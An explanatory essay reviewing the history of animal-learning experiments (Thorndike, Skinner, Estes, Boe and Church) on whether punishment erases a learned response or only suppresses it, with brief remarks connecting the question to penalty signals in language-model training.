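# Does punishment eliminate a learned behavior or only suppress it?

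## What would show that a behavior has been eliminated and not just suppressed?

In experimental psychology, punishment means following an action with an aversive event, such as an electric shock. The action often becomes rarer or stops. Psychologists have disagreed since the 1930s about whether punishment removes what the animal had learned or leaves the learning intact and only suppresses the behavior, which then returns once the punishment ends. Developers of AI language models now face a version of this question, since part of their training makes unwanted outputs less likely, but most of the evidence comes from rats and pigeons.

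A rat described in *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior* (Church, 1963) illustrates the difficulty. The rat has learned to press a lever for food whenever it hears a sound. One day the sound comes on, the rat presses, and a shock begins. The rat squeaks and jumps back, the shock and the sound end, and it eats its food. Some trials later, the sound comes on and the rat walks toward the lever but does not press it.

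When a punished rat stops pressing a lever, it may have lost the habit, or it may only be afraid to press. If it still walks toward the lever, some of the training may survive, though rats also walk around for other reasons. Losing the habit would not necessarily reduce presses to zero. In *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938; republished by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2016), the psychologist B. F. Skinner noted that a hungry, untrained rat presses the lever a few times in an hour. A punished rat that never touches the lever is therefore doing less than an untrained rat would, which suggests fear more than forgetting. But Skinner also found that these exploratory presses become negligible after a day or two, so the fair comparison is with an untrained rat that is equally familiar with the box.

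Psychologists call the lever press an operant response, meaning an action whose frequency depends on its consequences. A schedule is the rule that determines which presses earn food. On a fixed-interval schedule, the first press after a set time, say four minutes, earns food; on a variable-interval schedule, the time varies around an average. Extinction means withholding the food so that pressing declines without shock. Since an experimenter can combine food and shock in any way, Church distinguishes four procedures: food alone (training), food and shock together (punishment-training), shock alone (punishment-extinction) and neither (extinction).

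The two punishment procedures differ in whether pressing still produces food, which matters once the shocks end. If it does, a rat that tries a single press is rewarded with food, and what looks like recovery of the old habit may be partly new learning. If pressing no longer produces food, every press must come from the earlier training.

### Negative reinforcement, punishment and penalty

Psychologists now use "negative reinforcement" to mean strengthening a response by removing something aversive. For example, a rat presses a lever more often because pressing it switches off a shock. In 1938, Skinner used the term for punishment, such as a slap or shock that follows a lever press and makes the rat press less often.

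*B. F. Skinner's evolving views of punishment* (Colombo dos Santos and de Carvalho Neto, 2019) traces how Skinner's use of the term "negative reinforcement" changed. In 1935 he classified reinforcing stimuli as positive or negative according to whether they raised or lowered the strength of a response, which made punishment the opposite of reward. By 1938 he doubted that punishment subtracts anything from a habit, but he kept the label. By 1953 he had changed the definition. *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 12* (B. F. Skinner Foundation) defines a negative reinforcer as "any stimulus the withdrawal of which strengthens behavior". In a 1979 autobiography Skinner admitted, "I had first used the term 'negative reinforcement', incorrectly, to mean 'punishment'."

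Something close to the 1938 usage of "negative reinforcement" has reappeared in machine learning. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, study training in which a language model attempts problems whose answers can be checked. They split the training signal into a part that reinforces correct responses and a part that penalizes incorrect ones, and call the second part "negative sample reinforcement". In psychology, "negative reinforcement" now usually means strengthening a behavior by removing something unpleasant. *ResRL* (2026), on the same kind of training, uses the plainer word "penalty" for the signal from incorrect responses.

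Here, "punishment" means making an aversive event follow an animal's or person's response. Skinner's later definition, in a passage from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 12*, also included removing something the animal wants. "Penalty" means a below-average or negative training signal attached to a model's output. Using separate terms leaves open whether the two processes have anything in common beyond making a behavior rarer.

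This definition of punishment covers only what the experimenter does. Some psychologists prefer a functional definition, which counts an event as punishment only if it reduces responding. That has its uses, but it would make punishment effective by definition, when experiments ought to determine whether it is. A shock too weak to change responding, for example, would not count as punishment.

A behavior is suppressed if it occurs less often, whether or not the learning behind it remains. It counts as eliminated only if the decrease also persists in every available test for the behavior's return.

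### Tests for return

While the shocks continue, a rat that has lost the habit of pressing the lever can behave the same as one that is afraid to press it. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the conditions and see whether the pressing returns.

The obvious test is to stop the punishment and see whether lever pressing increases. Psychologists call this increase recovery, or compensatory recovery if the animals press enough extra to make up for the responses they missed. If food is also withheld (extinction), full recovery rules out elimination. The experiment needs a comparison group of unpunished rats, because pressing falls during extinction even without punishment, and punished rats can at best return to the unpunished group's level.

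A failure to recover is much harder to interpret. In one experiment in Skinner's 1938 book, four rats were already in extinction when the lever began to slap their paws at each press. The slaps continued for the last forty minutes of one session and all of the next. When they stopped, the rats hardly pressed. Skinner declined to call this a loss of the habit, because the slapping had gone on long enough to make the lever itself frightening, and the rats then pressed too seldom to learn that pressing was safe and lose their fear. Other rats that were slapped for only ten minutes recovered completely.

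A second source of food makes the result even harder to interpret. In *Disinhibition of ventral tegmental area during initial punishment learning* (2026), rats could press two levers for food, and every tenth press on one of them also brought a shock. When the rats later had both levers without shocks, they still strongly preferred the one that had never brought a shock, at least for the length of that test. But they had no need to try the other lever, so the test doesn't show what they would have done if it had been the only one.

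Another test is to change the surroundings. Marchant, Campbell and colleagues (2018) describe the usual design in *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment*. Rats learn to press in one context, are punished for pressing in another, and then return to the first. The contexts can be boxes that differ in smell, appearance and feel. If the rats press significantly more in the training context than in the punishment context, this is called renewal. Presses earn nothing during the test, so relearning cannot explain the increase. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton cites renewal after extinction as part of the case that extinction does not erase the original learning.

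Even if the test shows no renewal, the behavior may still be only suppressed. The lever is present in both contexts, so an animal that fears the lever itself may avoid pressing it in either one.

The experimenter can also wait and test again later. *Common neurocircuitry mediating drug and fear relapse in preclinical models* describes how Pavlov saw an extinguished salivary response return when a dog was tested after a delay, an effect still called spontaneous recovery. Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026), in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*, define it as the return of an eliminated response after time away from the extinction conditions. (They use "eliminated" in a weaker sense than the one adopted here.) In Skinner's version of the test, a rat pressed a lever without reward until it had nearly stopped. The next day it went into the box as usual but found food there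 and did not touch the lever. This kept its routine the same without rewarding the response or extinguishing it further. The day after that, the rat began pressing many times faster than it had at the end of extinction.

The psychologist Youtz, whose results Skinner's 1938 book reports, found that second extinction curves contained 28 to 58 percent as many responses as the first. Such a return of responding shows that the low rate at the end of the earlier session did not measure how much of the behavior the animal had retained. A behavior that has not returned after two days could still return after two months, but over a long enough wait the animal may also forget the original training for reasons unrelated to punishment.

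Another test is to reward the response again, which psychologists call reacquisition. If pressing comes back quickly, some of the old learning has probably survived. Two things can make the result misleading. First, food may prompt a hungry rat to press whether or not pressing earned it. Skinner tested this with a rat whose pressing had been thoroughly extinguished. After three free pellets, it pressed only five times in the next 18 minutes. It then earned three pellets by pressing and went on to press many more times without reward. Second, a rat that is too frightened to press can't discover that pressing is rewarded again.

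A careful test compares the punished animal with one that never learned the response, because quick relearning means little without knowing how quickly a beginner learns. The difference in speed is called the saving. It may be impossible to detect for a response as simple as a lever press. Skinner found that a single reward often brought a new rat almost at once to its full rate of pressing, and noted that "there is no possible improvement upon an instantaneous change". Those rats had already received 50 to 200 pellets from the food dispenser, so they knew that its sound meant a pellet. Without that preparation they would have learned more slowly, and the trained rats' memory of the dispenser would have been mistaken for a memory of the lever.

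Even a well-matched comparison can mislead. If the punished rat relearns as fast as the beginner learns, the habit may be gone, or it may be intact and speeding up relearning while fear slows it by the same amount. If the punished rat is slower than the beginner, loss of the old learning cannot be the whole explanation, because losing all of it would only make the rat as slow as a beginner. The rat must also have acquired something that interferes with relearning.

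All these tests can show that learning survived punishment, but none can prove that it is gone. If the behavior clearly returns even once, at least part of the learning was still there, though punishment may have weakened the habit somewhat as well as suppressing what remained. However often the behavior fails to return, it might still do so in another place, after a longer wait, or when the rat is hungrier. Researchers also keep adding tests. Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues study spontaneous recovery alongside resurgence, in which an extinguished response returns when a newer, rewarded response starts to be rewarded less. A claim of elimination is therefore provisional, and its strength depends on which tests have been run and how well.

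### How far responding falls, and for how long

Church (1963) and Solomon, in *Punishment* (1964), reviewed the experiments of their time and found the same four outcomes, which appear in order as punishment grows more intense. According to Solomon, the shocks for rats, cats and dogs ranged from roughly 0.1 to 4 milliamperes.

| Outcome | While punishment continues | After it stops |
|---|---|---|
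| Detection | The animal notices the shock, and may use it as a signal, but keeps responding | There is nothing to recover from |
| Temporary suppression | Responding falls | Responding recovers completely |
| Partial suppression | Responding falls | Some of the reduction lasts |
| Complete suppression | Responding stops | Nobody observes a recovery |

Solomon's phrase in the last line, "no observable recovery", does not mean that recovery is impossible, because what anyone observes depends on how long they look and which tests they run.

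The list combines two measurements that are better kept separate. Depth is how far responding falls while punishment is in force, and durability is how long it stays down afterwards. If a rat goes from ten presses a minute to one, the depth is 90 percent. If it is back at ten on the third day without shocks, the suppression lasted two days, though a 90 percent drop could also last an hour or a year.

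Skinner had met the same problem with reward. Colombo dos Santos and de Carvalho Neto quote a 1933 paper in which he separated the immediate strength of a response from its resistance to extinction and found "no simple relation between them". Further rewards kept increasing resistance after the response had reached its full strength. Counting responses may miss a similar difference after punishment. Once a rat has stopped pressing a lever, the count of presses cannot fall any further, but rats that stopped after one weak shock and rats that stopped after one strong shock might stay away from the lever for different lengths of time.

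A 1955 experiment by Hunt and Brady, which Church reviews, shows that two procedures can suppress a behavior to a similar depth but differ in how long the suppression lasts. Rats pressed a lever for food on a variable-interval schedule, and a three-minute signal came on occasionally. For some rats, every press during the signal brought a shock. The others received two shocks at the end of the signal whether or not they pressed. Pressing during the signal stopped almost entirely in both groups. After the shocks ended, the suppression lasted considerably longer in the rats whose shocks had not depended on pressing.

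The degree of suppression can also change while punishment continues. In *Instrumental aversion coding in the basolateral amygdala*, rats received a 0.4-milliampere shock for every tenth press on one of two levers, over six sessions. Pressing on that lever dropped and then gradually rose again, though the shocks continued. A report that punishment "reduced responding by half" is therefore hard to use unless it includes when responding was measured.

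To find out whether a punished behavior is gone for good, an experimenter has to stop the punishment and keep testing. Church illustrates the effects of intensity with a study by Karsh in which rats ran down an alley to food and a shock. Rats given 150 volts slowed down but kept running, while those given 300 or 600 volts stopped within a few trials. Stronger shocks clearly suppressed running more, but they continued throughout the 40 days of testing that Church describes, so we can't tell whether the rats that stopped would have started again without them. Masserman did keep observing after the punishment ended, using cats that had received a shock or a blast of air at the moment of eating. Most of them refused to eat in the apparatus for months without further punishment, although they were severely deprived of food.

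## Why did Thorndike, Skinner and Estes conclude that punishment only suppresses?

Masserman's cats refused food for months, but the best-known early experiments on punishment found much weaker effects. Between 1931 and 1944, three American psychologists, Edward Thorndike, Skinner and William Estes, gave up the idea that punishment undoes what reward has taught. Thorndike decided that punishment barely weakens a habit, while Skinner and Estes found that it suppressed behavior sharply but that the effect wore off.

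### Thorndike and the word "wrong"

In Thorndike's original law of effect, reward and punishment had opposite effects. The 1913 version, which Church quotes, says that a connection between a situation and a response grows stronger when a "satisfying state of affairs" follows it and weaker when an "annoying state of affairs" does. Thorndike defined an annoying state as one that an animal does nothing to preserve and often acts to end. On this view, a shock should weaken a habit just as food strengthens it.

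By 1931 Thorndike had dropped the half of the law of effect that dealt with punishment. Keller and Schoenfeld (1950), in *Principles of Psychology*, quote his new position that "annoyers" do not, in general, weaken the connections they follow. In 1932 he reported that rewarding a connection always strengthened it substantially, whereas "punishing it weakened it little or not at all". When punishment did help, he thought, it worked indirectly, by making behavior more variable until the right response occurred and was rewarded. The 1932 report was a monograph on animal learning, but most of the experiments that changed his mind used people, and the punishment was usually the word "wrong".

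Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, describes how these experiments worked. People had to learn arbitrary pairings, such as which number went with which word, by guessing. After each guess the experimenter said "right" or "wrong", and sometimes added a small fine or an electric shock for a wrong guess. Thorndike then compared how often people repeated a wrong guess with the rate expected by chance, which was 20 percent when there were five possible answers.

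The choice of baseline matters because people have favorite answers and may repeat them anyway. Suppose that people repeat 35 percent of their guesses when they get no feedback and 25 percent after hearing "wrong". Hearing "wrong" has made repetition less likely, but compared with a baseline of 20 percent, it seems to have strengthened the answer. Some experimenters who measured the rate of repetition without feedback found that "wrong" weakened answers about as much as "right" strengthened them. Thorndike and his colleagues found no such weakening when they allowed for favorite answers, so the baseline may not explain the whole disagreement.

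They also tried following a guess with a meaningless click. People repeated guesses more often after a click than after "wrong", which looks like evidence that "wrong" had weakened them. Thorndike's group replied that a click is ambiguous, so people could take it as a sign of success and reward themselves. Postman thought this came close to assuming the conclusion it was meant to support. He also pointed out that most of the tasks had one right answer and several wrong ones, which made the right answer stand out. When another psychologist, Dand, used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, "wrong" clearly weakened the guesses it followed.

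It is doubtful whether "wrong" was a punishment. A bad guess in an arbitrary task doesn't reflect on anyone's intelligence, so people may have treated the word only as information that they should try another answer. Thorndike's experiments are therefore weak evidence about slaps and shocks. They also measured only whether people gave an answer less often after being told it was wrong, so they have little bearing on whether punished behavior returns.

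### Skinner's slapping lever

Skinner used a physical punisher on rats. When a rat pressed the lever, an electric hammer behind the wall of the box could drive the lever sharply upward and slap the rat's paws.

Skinner's interpretation of the results depends on what he called the reserve, which is the number of times an animal will still make a response after the rewards stop. Each reward adds to the reserve, and each unrewarded response uses some of it up. How fast the animal responds depends on both the size of the reserve and the animal's state. A frightened rat may press slowly and still have as many presses left as before. Colombo dos Santos and de Carvalho Neto explain that this gave Skinner two possible reasons why a punished rat presses less. Punishment might remove responses from the reserve, which would make it the opposite of reward, or it might only slow their release.

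Extinction ought to show whether the slaps remove presses from the rat's reserve or only frighten it. Suppose a rat has 200 presses in reserve when the food stops. If the slaps remove 50 of them, it will make only 150 before it gives up. If the slaps only frighten it, it will press less for a while but eventually make all 200.

In Skinner's main experiment, eight hungry rats first earned food by pressing a lever in three sessions, probably on a four-minute fixed interval. Skinner did not state the interval. Colombo dos Santos and de Carvalho Neto infer it from Estes's later work, which Skinner supervised, and from a 1961 account by Holland and Skinner. The rats then had two 120-minute sessions of extinction on successive days. For half of them, every press in the first ten minutes brought a slap. These rats fell behind the others, but by the end of the second session the two groups had made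 practically the same average number of presses.

Skinner inferred that the rat had eventually made all the responses in its reserve, so the slaps had removed none. He saw "no evidence whatsoever" of a process opposite to reward. He attributed the temporary drop to emotion. He thought the slap upset the rat, which suppressed any behavior connected with feeding, and that in time the lever and the first movements of pressing would upset it too. But he did not measure this emotion separately. In his theory, any effect that delayed responses without reducing their total was emotional by definition.

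Because the rats got no food during extinction, the equal totals are good evidence that the learning survived, whether or not one accepts the idea of a reserve. They are weaker evidence that the slaps removed none of it, because each group had only four rats. On the days before extinction, the group that later received slaps had made about 25 percent fewer presses per pellet than the other group. Skinner therefore expected it to make fewer presses in extinction, and he considered the equal totals more significant because it did not. But a gap that large between groups with the same history also shows how much groups of four can differ by chance, so the loss of a tenth of the reserve could easily have gone unnoticed.

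The four rats that Skinner had slapped for longer, in an earlier experiment, did not recover. He admitted that this looked like a loss from the reserve, but he attributed it to fear because the rats in the ten-minute experiment had recovered fully. Keller and Schoenfeld, more cautiously, noted that longer slapping seemed to have a more lasting effect, but that it couldn't be called permanent because Skinner ran no further extinction tests. When he rewarded pressing again, the rate rose much as it had in the original training. That doesn't show whether the effect was permanent, since rats learn to press a lever quickly anyway.

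Skinner also tried slapping rats for a response that still earned food. Twelve rats received a pellet every four minutes and a slap between pellets. Their rate of pressing fell clearly on only one of the four days with slaps. In later sessions, the lever slapped some of these rats at every press, and they pressed no less. When the slaps stopped they pressed less, and when the slaps resumed they pressed more. By then the slap was apparently no longer unpleasant enough to deter them, so we can learn little about punishment from these later sessions.

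Skinner warned that the slap was relatively weak and not necessarily comparable to a strong shock. Its force may also have varied with how hard each rat pressed, a criticism that Silva (2019) repeats in *Efeitos Permanentes versus Temporários da Punição*, though Skinner believed that a rat pressed with nearly the same force each time. He still doubted that a stronger punisher would work differently. He argued that if severe punishment could reduce the reserve, mild punishment should reduce it a little, and tests as delicate as his should have detected that. Severe punishment might only conceal the effect by causing a stronger and more lasting emotion.

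This argument assumes that the effect of punishment on the reserve grows smoothly from zero. There could instead be a threshold below which punishment only frightens an animal for a while. The explanation based on lasting emotion is also hard to test, because no failure to recover can count against the theory if every one is taken as a sign of lasting fear.

### Estes's shock experiments

In *Outline of a Theory of Punishment*, Estes (1967) recalls that he was uncomfortable with Thorndike's lopsided law of effect because it seemed odd to him that reward and punishment should have evolved to work in entirely different ways. He also noticed that both Thorndike and Skinner had used very mild punishers. He therefore gave rats electric shocks for pressing a lever, and described the results in a 1944 monograph. The shocks suppressed pressing so reliably that he began to think punishment might be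 the opposite of reward. He changed his mind because pressing often increased again when the shocks stopped.

Experiment A was the closest to Skinner's. According to Silva, sixteen hungry rats had three training sessions on a four-minute fixed interval and then three one-hour sessions of extinction. Half of them received shocks for pressing, at most one every thirty seconds, from the fifth to the twentieth minute of the first extinction session. (Church says the punishment lasted ten minutes.) The shocked rats' pressing fell at once and then gradually recovered, and by the end the two groups had made proportionally similar numbers of presses. Estes called this compensatory recovery.

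"Proportionally" refers to a correction in which Estes multiplied the punished rats' presses in extinction by the ratio of the two groups' average presses in the last session with food. If the unpunished rats had averaged 120 presses and the punished rats 100, he would have multiplied the punished rats' later counts by 1.2. This allows for differences between the groups before the shocks, but it means the claim of equal totals is about adjusted numbers. Silva adds that Estes did not specify the strength of the shock.

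Experiments B and C used what Estes called severe shock. Church compares them with Experiment A by how many presses the rats made before pressing died out and how long that took.

| Experiment | Shock during extinction | Total presses | Time to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mild, 10 minutes | No effect | No effect |
| B | Severe, 10 minutes | Fewer | No effect |
| C | Severe, 1 hour | Fewer | Shorter |

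In Experiment B the punished rats took as long as the others to stop pressing but pressed less in the meantime, so they never made up all the responses they had missed. By Skinner's test, the severe shock had reduced the reserve, unless some fear remained when testing ended. Counting presses cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Keller and Schoenfeld summarize the results slightly differently, saying that even long, severe punishment left the time to extinction unchanged. But they agree with Church that severe shocks reduced the number of presses, and they add that a long period of mild punishment did too.

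Experiment F looks like an exception, because Estes reported compensatory recovery after forty minutes of shocks. He trained one group of rats for five hours on the four-minute schedule and two groups for one hour. All three groups then had forty minutes of extinction, during which every press brought a shock for the five-hour group and for one of the one-hour groups. On each of the next four days, all the rats had an hour of extinction without shocks. The punished rats with one hour of training recovered until they were pressing about as fast as the unpunished rats, while those with five hours of training overtook the unpunished rats.

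However, the unpunished rats had only one hour of training, while the punished rats had five. Rats with five hours would probably have pressed more in extinction anyway, so the punished rats could have overtaken the unpunished ones without making up for the presses they had missed. To rule this out, Estes would have needed an unpunished group with five hours of training, and he does not mention one in his 1967 account.

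Catching up in rate can also be misleading, because every group's rate falls toward zero in extinction. Suppose that unpunished rats make 100, 60, 30 and 10 presses in four sessions, while punished rats make 10, 40, 30 and 10. The punished rats catch up by the third session, but they make only 90 presses in total, compared with 200 for the unpunished rats. Skinner's equal totals are therefore stronger evidence of full recovery than rates that converge.

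In Experiment F, pressing rose when the shocks stopped, even though it still earned no food. Estes reasoned that if punishment merely sped up extinction, pressing should have kept declining, so something must have been suppressing it.

Estes considered two simple explanations of the rise. One was that shock makes the box unlike the place where the rat learned to press, and removing the shock makes it familiar again. The other was that getting no food is an improvement on getting no food and a shock. If either were right, recovery would be relatively greater after stronger shocks, because the change is bigger when they stop, but Estes found that it was relatively smaller.

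Another possibility is that the shock signaled that food was unavailable, because the rats in these experiments received shocks only when pressing no longer earned food. Azrin and Holz proposed this in 1966, as Shahan, Sutton and colleagues (2023) note in *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment*. When the shocks stopped, the rats would have had reason to try the lever again, which may well have contributed to the recovery. But signaling alone does not explain why recovery was weaker after stronger shocks, since a mild shock that the rats could feel would have been just as informative.

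### Fear of the box

Estes's explanation drew on an experiment he had published with Skinner in 1941. They had found that if a signal regularly comes before a shock, the signal alone makes a rat do less of whatever it is doing, such as pressing a lever for food, an effect called conditioned suppression. Estes realized that punishment creates similar conditions, because a rat shocked for pressing a lever is also shocked in a particular box, with particular sights and smells. If these become frightening, the rat will press less because it is afraid of the place, and its habit of pressing could be intact.

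If that is right, it should not matter much whether pressing causes the shocks. Estes tested this in Experiment I, which Church compares with Experiment B. In both, rats learned to press on a variable-interval schedule averaging one minute, then received shocks during ten minutes of extinction. Every press brought a shock in Experiment B, while in Experiment I the shocks came about every thirty seconds, but never during or immediately after a press. Pressing fell by a similar amount in both.

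Church judged that the two effects were of the same order of magnitude, but that the data could not show them to be equal. He also noted that experimenters comparing the two procedures had not matched the number and timing of the shocks. Later studies with other arrangements found differences, and he concluded from them that shocks suppress a response more when the response produces them. Experiment I therefore shows that shocks can suppress pressing even when pressing does not produce them, but it does not show that the connection between pressing and shock is irrelevant.

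Estes's explanation also implies that a rat's fear should fade if it spends time in the box without shocks, even if it can't press the lever. Estes tested this in Experiment J. Two groups of rats learned to press on the four-minute schedule and then had ten minutes in which every press brought a shock and no food. Estes removed the levers and put one group back in the boxes for two one-hour periods, while the other group stayed out. Both groups then had six one-hour extinction sessions with the lever present.

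The rats that had spent time in the box recovered much faster. Keller and Schoenfeld report that these rats pressed a little less at the start, but otherwise their extinction curve looked like that of rats that had never been shocked. Estes attributed the small remaining effect to the lever and the movements of pressing. These had also preceded the shocks, and the rats had not had a chance to get used to them again.

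Experiment J is the best evidence in the series for the fear explanation. The rats in the box had no lever, so they could not have discovered that pressing was safe. The idea that shock signaled the absence of food does not fit well either, because after two hours with neither shock nor food, the rats should, if anything, have learned that the absence of shock does not mean food is available.

The result also suggests that Skinner's rats recovered after ten minutes of slaps because they then spent almost four more hours in the box without being slapped. But the punishment in Experiment J was just as short, so it does not show that a rat would recover as easily after hours of severe shock.

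### The cases that did not recover

In 1967, Estes wrote that the main limitation of his explanation, given the facts available when he proposed it, was that prolonged, severe punishment could evidently delay recovery "indefinitely". Fear of the box does not easily account for this, because the fear should fade as the rat spends more time there without being hurt.

Estes had therefore added a second mechanism in the 1940s. He suggested that with enough punishment, the rat learns to withdraw from the lever. Since it cannot withdraw and press at the same time, pressing may not return even after much of the fear has gone. Estes later considered this the weak part of the theory, partly because he had not based it on direct observation of rats learning to withdraw.

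Estes held that punishment suppresses a response without erasing it, and he found that the suppression usually wears off. The second mechanism shows that suppression could last even without erasure. A rat that has learned to stay away from a lever might never press it again, even though it retains everything it learned about pressing.

Later accounts often conflated the two. Keller and Schoenfeld reported that severe shocks had reduced the number of presses in extinction, but they mainly concluded that the effects of punishment "are likely to be impermanent". Shahan and colleagues likewise say that Estes's results contributed to the view that punishment has only indirect and temporary effects. In 1967, Estes himself recalled a more qualified finding, that suppression was deeper and lasted longer when the shocks were stronger and the punishment was longer. That same year, Boe and Church published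 an experiment based on Estes's that used shocks of five measured strengths.

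## Can strong punishment stop a response for good?

Boe and Church tried to reproduce Estes's compensatory recovery and did not find it. Their design, which Silva describes, followed Estes's Experiment A in most respects. Sixty rats pressed a lever for food in three sessions on a four-minute fixed-interval schedule, then had nine one-hour extinction sessions. From the fifth to the twentieth minute of the first extinction session, five of the six groups received shocks for pressing. The shocks were 35, 50, 75, 120 or 220 volts, depending on the group (about 0.23, 0.33, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.47 milliamperes). The sixth group received no shocks.

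Pressing fell abruptly during the fifteen minutes of shocks, and fell further at higher voltages. The rats then spent another eight hours and forty minutes in the box over the remaining sessions, without shocks or food, but the shocked groups never caught up with the unshocked group. The more the shocks had suppressed pressing, the less it recovered afterwards.

"Drew level" here refers to a cumulative score. Boe and Church calculated each rat's presses in each extinction session as a percentage of its presses in the last session with food, then added up the percentages from session to session. A rat that made 200 presses in the last food session and then 20, 30 and 10 in extinction would have cumulative scores of 10, 25 and 30 percent. Boe and Church then compared the groups' median scores.

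The presses a rat missed during the shocks keep this running total lower, so a shocked rat can catch up only by later pressing more than an unshocked rat. The gap at the end shows that the shocked rats did not make up what they had missed. It is weaker evidence that punishment was still suppressing their pressing in the ninth session, because by then even unshocked rats press very little. When Silva repeated the experiment on a small scale, the unshocked rats made a median of four presses in the last hour.

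Stronger shocks produced a larger shortfall. By Skinner's test of equal totals, punishment had reduced the reserve, unless the rats were still too frightened to press after more than eight hours without a shock.

Boe and Church thought that Skinner and Estes had seen full recovery because their punishers were mild and poorly controlled. Estes didn't specify the strength of his shock, but Silva guesses from the rats' behavior that it was probably weaker than the weakest shock Boe and Church used. Silva may be right, but he is inferring the shock's strength from its effect, so his guess can't also be used as evidence that weak shocks have temporary effects.

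### How strong a shock has to be

Experimenters often report the voltage of a shock, but its effect depends on the current that reaches the animal, and the current also depends on the resistance in the circuit. Boe and Church used 150,000 ohms. Karsh, whose 1962 runway experiment Church treats as representative, used 250,000. Dividing voltage by resistance, Karsh's 150 volts come to about 0.6 milliamperes, which is less than Boe and Church got from 120 volts. (The animal's own resistance lowers all these figures somewhat.)

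Karsh gave rats 75 trials with food alone, then one trial a day with both food and a shock lasting a tenth of a second. In a 1966 experiment (abstract on the website Behaviorist Book Club), rats pressed a lever for food on variable-interval schedules averaging half a minute, one minute or three minutes. A separate schedule with the same average determined which presses brought a shock.

| Experiment | Current (milliamperes) | Effect while the shocks continued |
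|---|---|---|
| Karsh, running | 0.3 | No clear change |
| Karsh, running | 0.6 | Slower running |
| Karsh, running | 1.2 and 2.4 | Running stopped within a few trials |
| 1966, lever pressing | 0.2 and 0.4 | Little or no suppression |
| 1966, lever pressing | 0.6 | Pressing stopped in nearly all rats |

In the 1966 experiment, pressing was almost normal at one shock intensity and stopped completely at an intensity 0.2 milliamperes higher. An experimenter who tried only the weaker shocks might have agreed with Thorndike that punishment has little effect, while one who tried only the strongest might have concluded that it always works. Experimenters' choices of shock intensity probably caused some of the disagreement about punishment, especially when they did not measure the shocks.

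There is no single current at which punishment starts to work, however. Karsh's rats were still running at 0.6 milliamperes. Church also mentions a 1961 study by Annau and Kamin in which 0.28 milliamperes suppressed a response that produced the shock, but was too weak to make a signal for shock suppress responding. This is a problem for Estes's theory that punishment works mainly by making the rat afraid of signals and surroundings. If a shock can punish without making a signal frightening enough to stop the rat, fear of the surroundings is unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least for weak shocks. Solomon reports that Storms, Boroczi and Broen found a difference between strains in 1963, with albino rats resisting punishment more than hooded rats, which have dark fur on the head and shoulders.

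Shocks through a metal floor are hard to keep constant because a rat can jump or shift its feet. Azrin and colleagues avoided this by implanting electrodes in the backs of pigeons. The birds pecked a key for food, and every peck brought a shock, usually lasting less than a tenth of a second. Each bird went through many sessions at different voltages, including zero, so the researchers could compare its pecking across voltages. The voltages rose step by step for some birds and came in mixed order for others. The order matters because, as Solomon notes, animals resist a strong shock better if the shocks have increased gradually. These experiments confirmed that the amount of suppression depends heavily on the shock's intensity.

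An average response rate can hide how suppression develops. In a 1968 experiment by Appel, also abstracted by Behaviorist Book Club, 33 rats pressed a lever for milk and received shocks during half-hour sessions. Stronger shocks produced lower average rates of pressing. The rats slowed down as the session went on and then stopped, rather than pressing at a slower, steady pace throughout. With stronger shocks, they stopped sooner, after fewer shocks, and took longer to recover between punishment sessions.

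Appel's result means that a strongly punished rat receives fewer shocks than a mildly punished one. It may press the lever a few times, receive a few shocks and never press again, while a mildly punished rat keeps pressing and being shocked for the whole session. Lasting suppression therefore doesn't require many shocks. The rat that stops early also has the least opportunity to notice if the shocks later end.

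### After the shocks end

By the early 1960s, experimenters were reporting suppression that outlasted the shocks. Solomon credits Storms, Boroczi and Broen with producing long-lasting suppression of lever pressing in rats in 1962, though he does not say how long they followed the animals. In a footnote added before publication, he cites three more papers from 1963, by Karsh, by Appel, and by Walters and Rogers, as showing that strong shocks produce lasting suppression.

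In a later experiment, reported in *Effectiveness of fixed ratio punishment and durability of its effects*, Storms and Boroczi (1966) trained hooded rats to press a bar for food on a fixed-interval schedule, then punished pressing with 0.6-milliampere shocks lasting from a quarter of a second to one second. Some rats were shocked for every press and others for every second, fourth or eighth press. All of them eventually stopped pressing. When they were put back in the apparatus two weeks later, several still did not press.

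Other rats did resume pressing, so at least some of their learning had survived both the complete stop and the two weeks that followed. Every rat had received the same current, so current alone could not predict which ones would start again. The rats that stayed away from the bar are harder to interpret. Some fear can fade in two weeks, but a rat that isn't pressing gains no experience of pressing safely. Even if the bar was delivering food again at the retest, these rats would have had to press it to find out.

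The longest follow-up in Church's review of punished habits comes from Boardman's 1962 report on a five-year-old boy who ran away from school, stole, set fires and rode his bicycle on a busy street. On the therapist's instructions, his parents punished each incident severely and immediately, for example by spanking him, refusing him meals or locking him out of the house. The main problems stopped within a week and did not return in the next eleven months. Another psychologist, Miller, predicted that the effect would be temporary and suggested that the boy may have improved partly because his parents were paying him more attention.

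Another reason the case is weak evidence of elimination is that the boy's parents would still have punished him for setting a fire, and he had no reason to think that they wouldn't.

### Animals that stopped eating

Some of the most lasting effects came from punishing animals as they ate. In 1950, Lichtenstein trained ten dogs to eat pellets while held in a stock. He then offered each dog food and gave it a two-second, 85-volt shock to the foreleg when it began to eat. The dogs stopped eating after an average of 1.7 shocks. On the next three days he offered them food twenty times a day without shocks, and they refused it every time. Three other dogs, which he shocked when the food appeared rather than when they ate it, kept eating.

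Masserman's cats refused food for months, longer than any of the rats went without recovering. Food was present on every trial in Lichtenstein's experiment, unlike in Boe and Church's, so the dogs had a strong reason to try again. Solomon writes that moderate shocks can suppress eating in dogs and cats "permanently", but the evidence on Lichtenstein's dogs in Church's account covers three days.

Solomon was surprised that eating was so easy to suppress, since animals need to eat to survive. He speculated that the difference depends on what is present at the moment of the shock. A dog shocked while eating is hungry and has food in front of it, so hunger or the food itself might become a signal for pain, and the shock might spoil its appetite. A rat shocked for pressing a lever is still a few steps and a few seconds away from eating, so the shock would be less closely tied to food.

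These studies are also limited because eating, unlike lever pressing, was not learned in the experiment. Lichtenstein taught his dogs to eat in a stock, but they already knew how to eat, and a dog that refused food there had surely not forgotten how. The feeding studies therefore show that suppression can last for months while the behavior remains intact. They count against the assumption that a response must have been lost if it stays away long enough, which is needed to conclude from Boe and Church's results that punishment eliminated the response.

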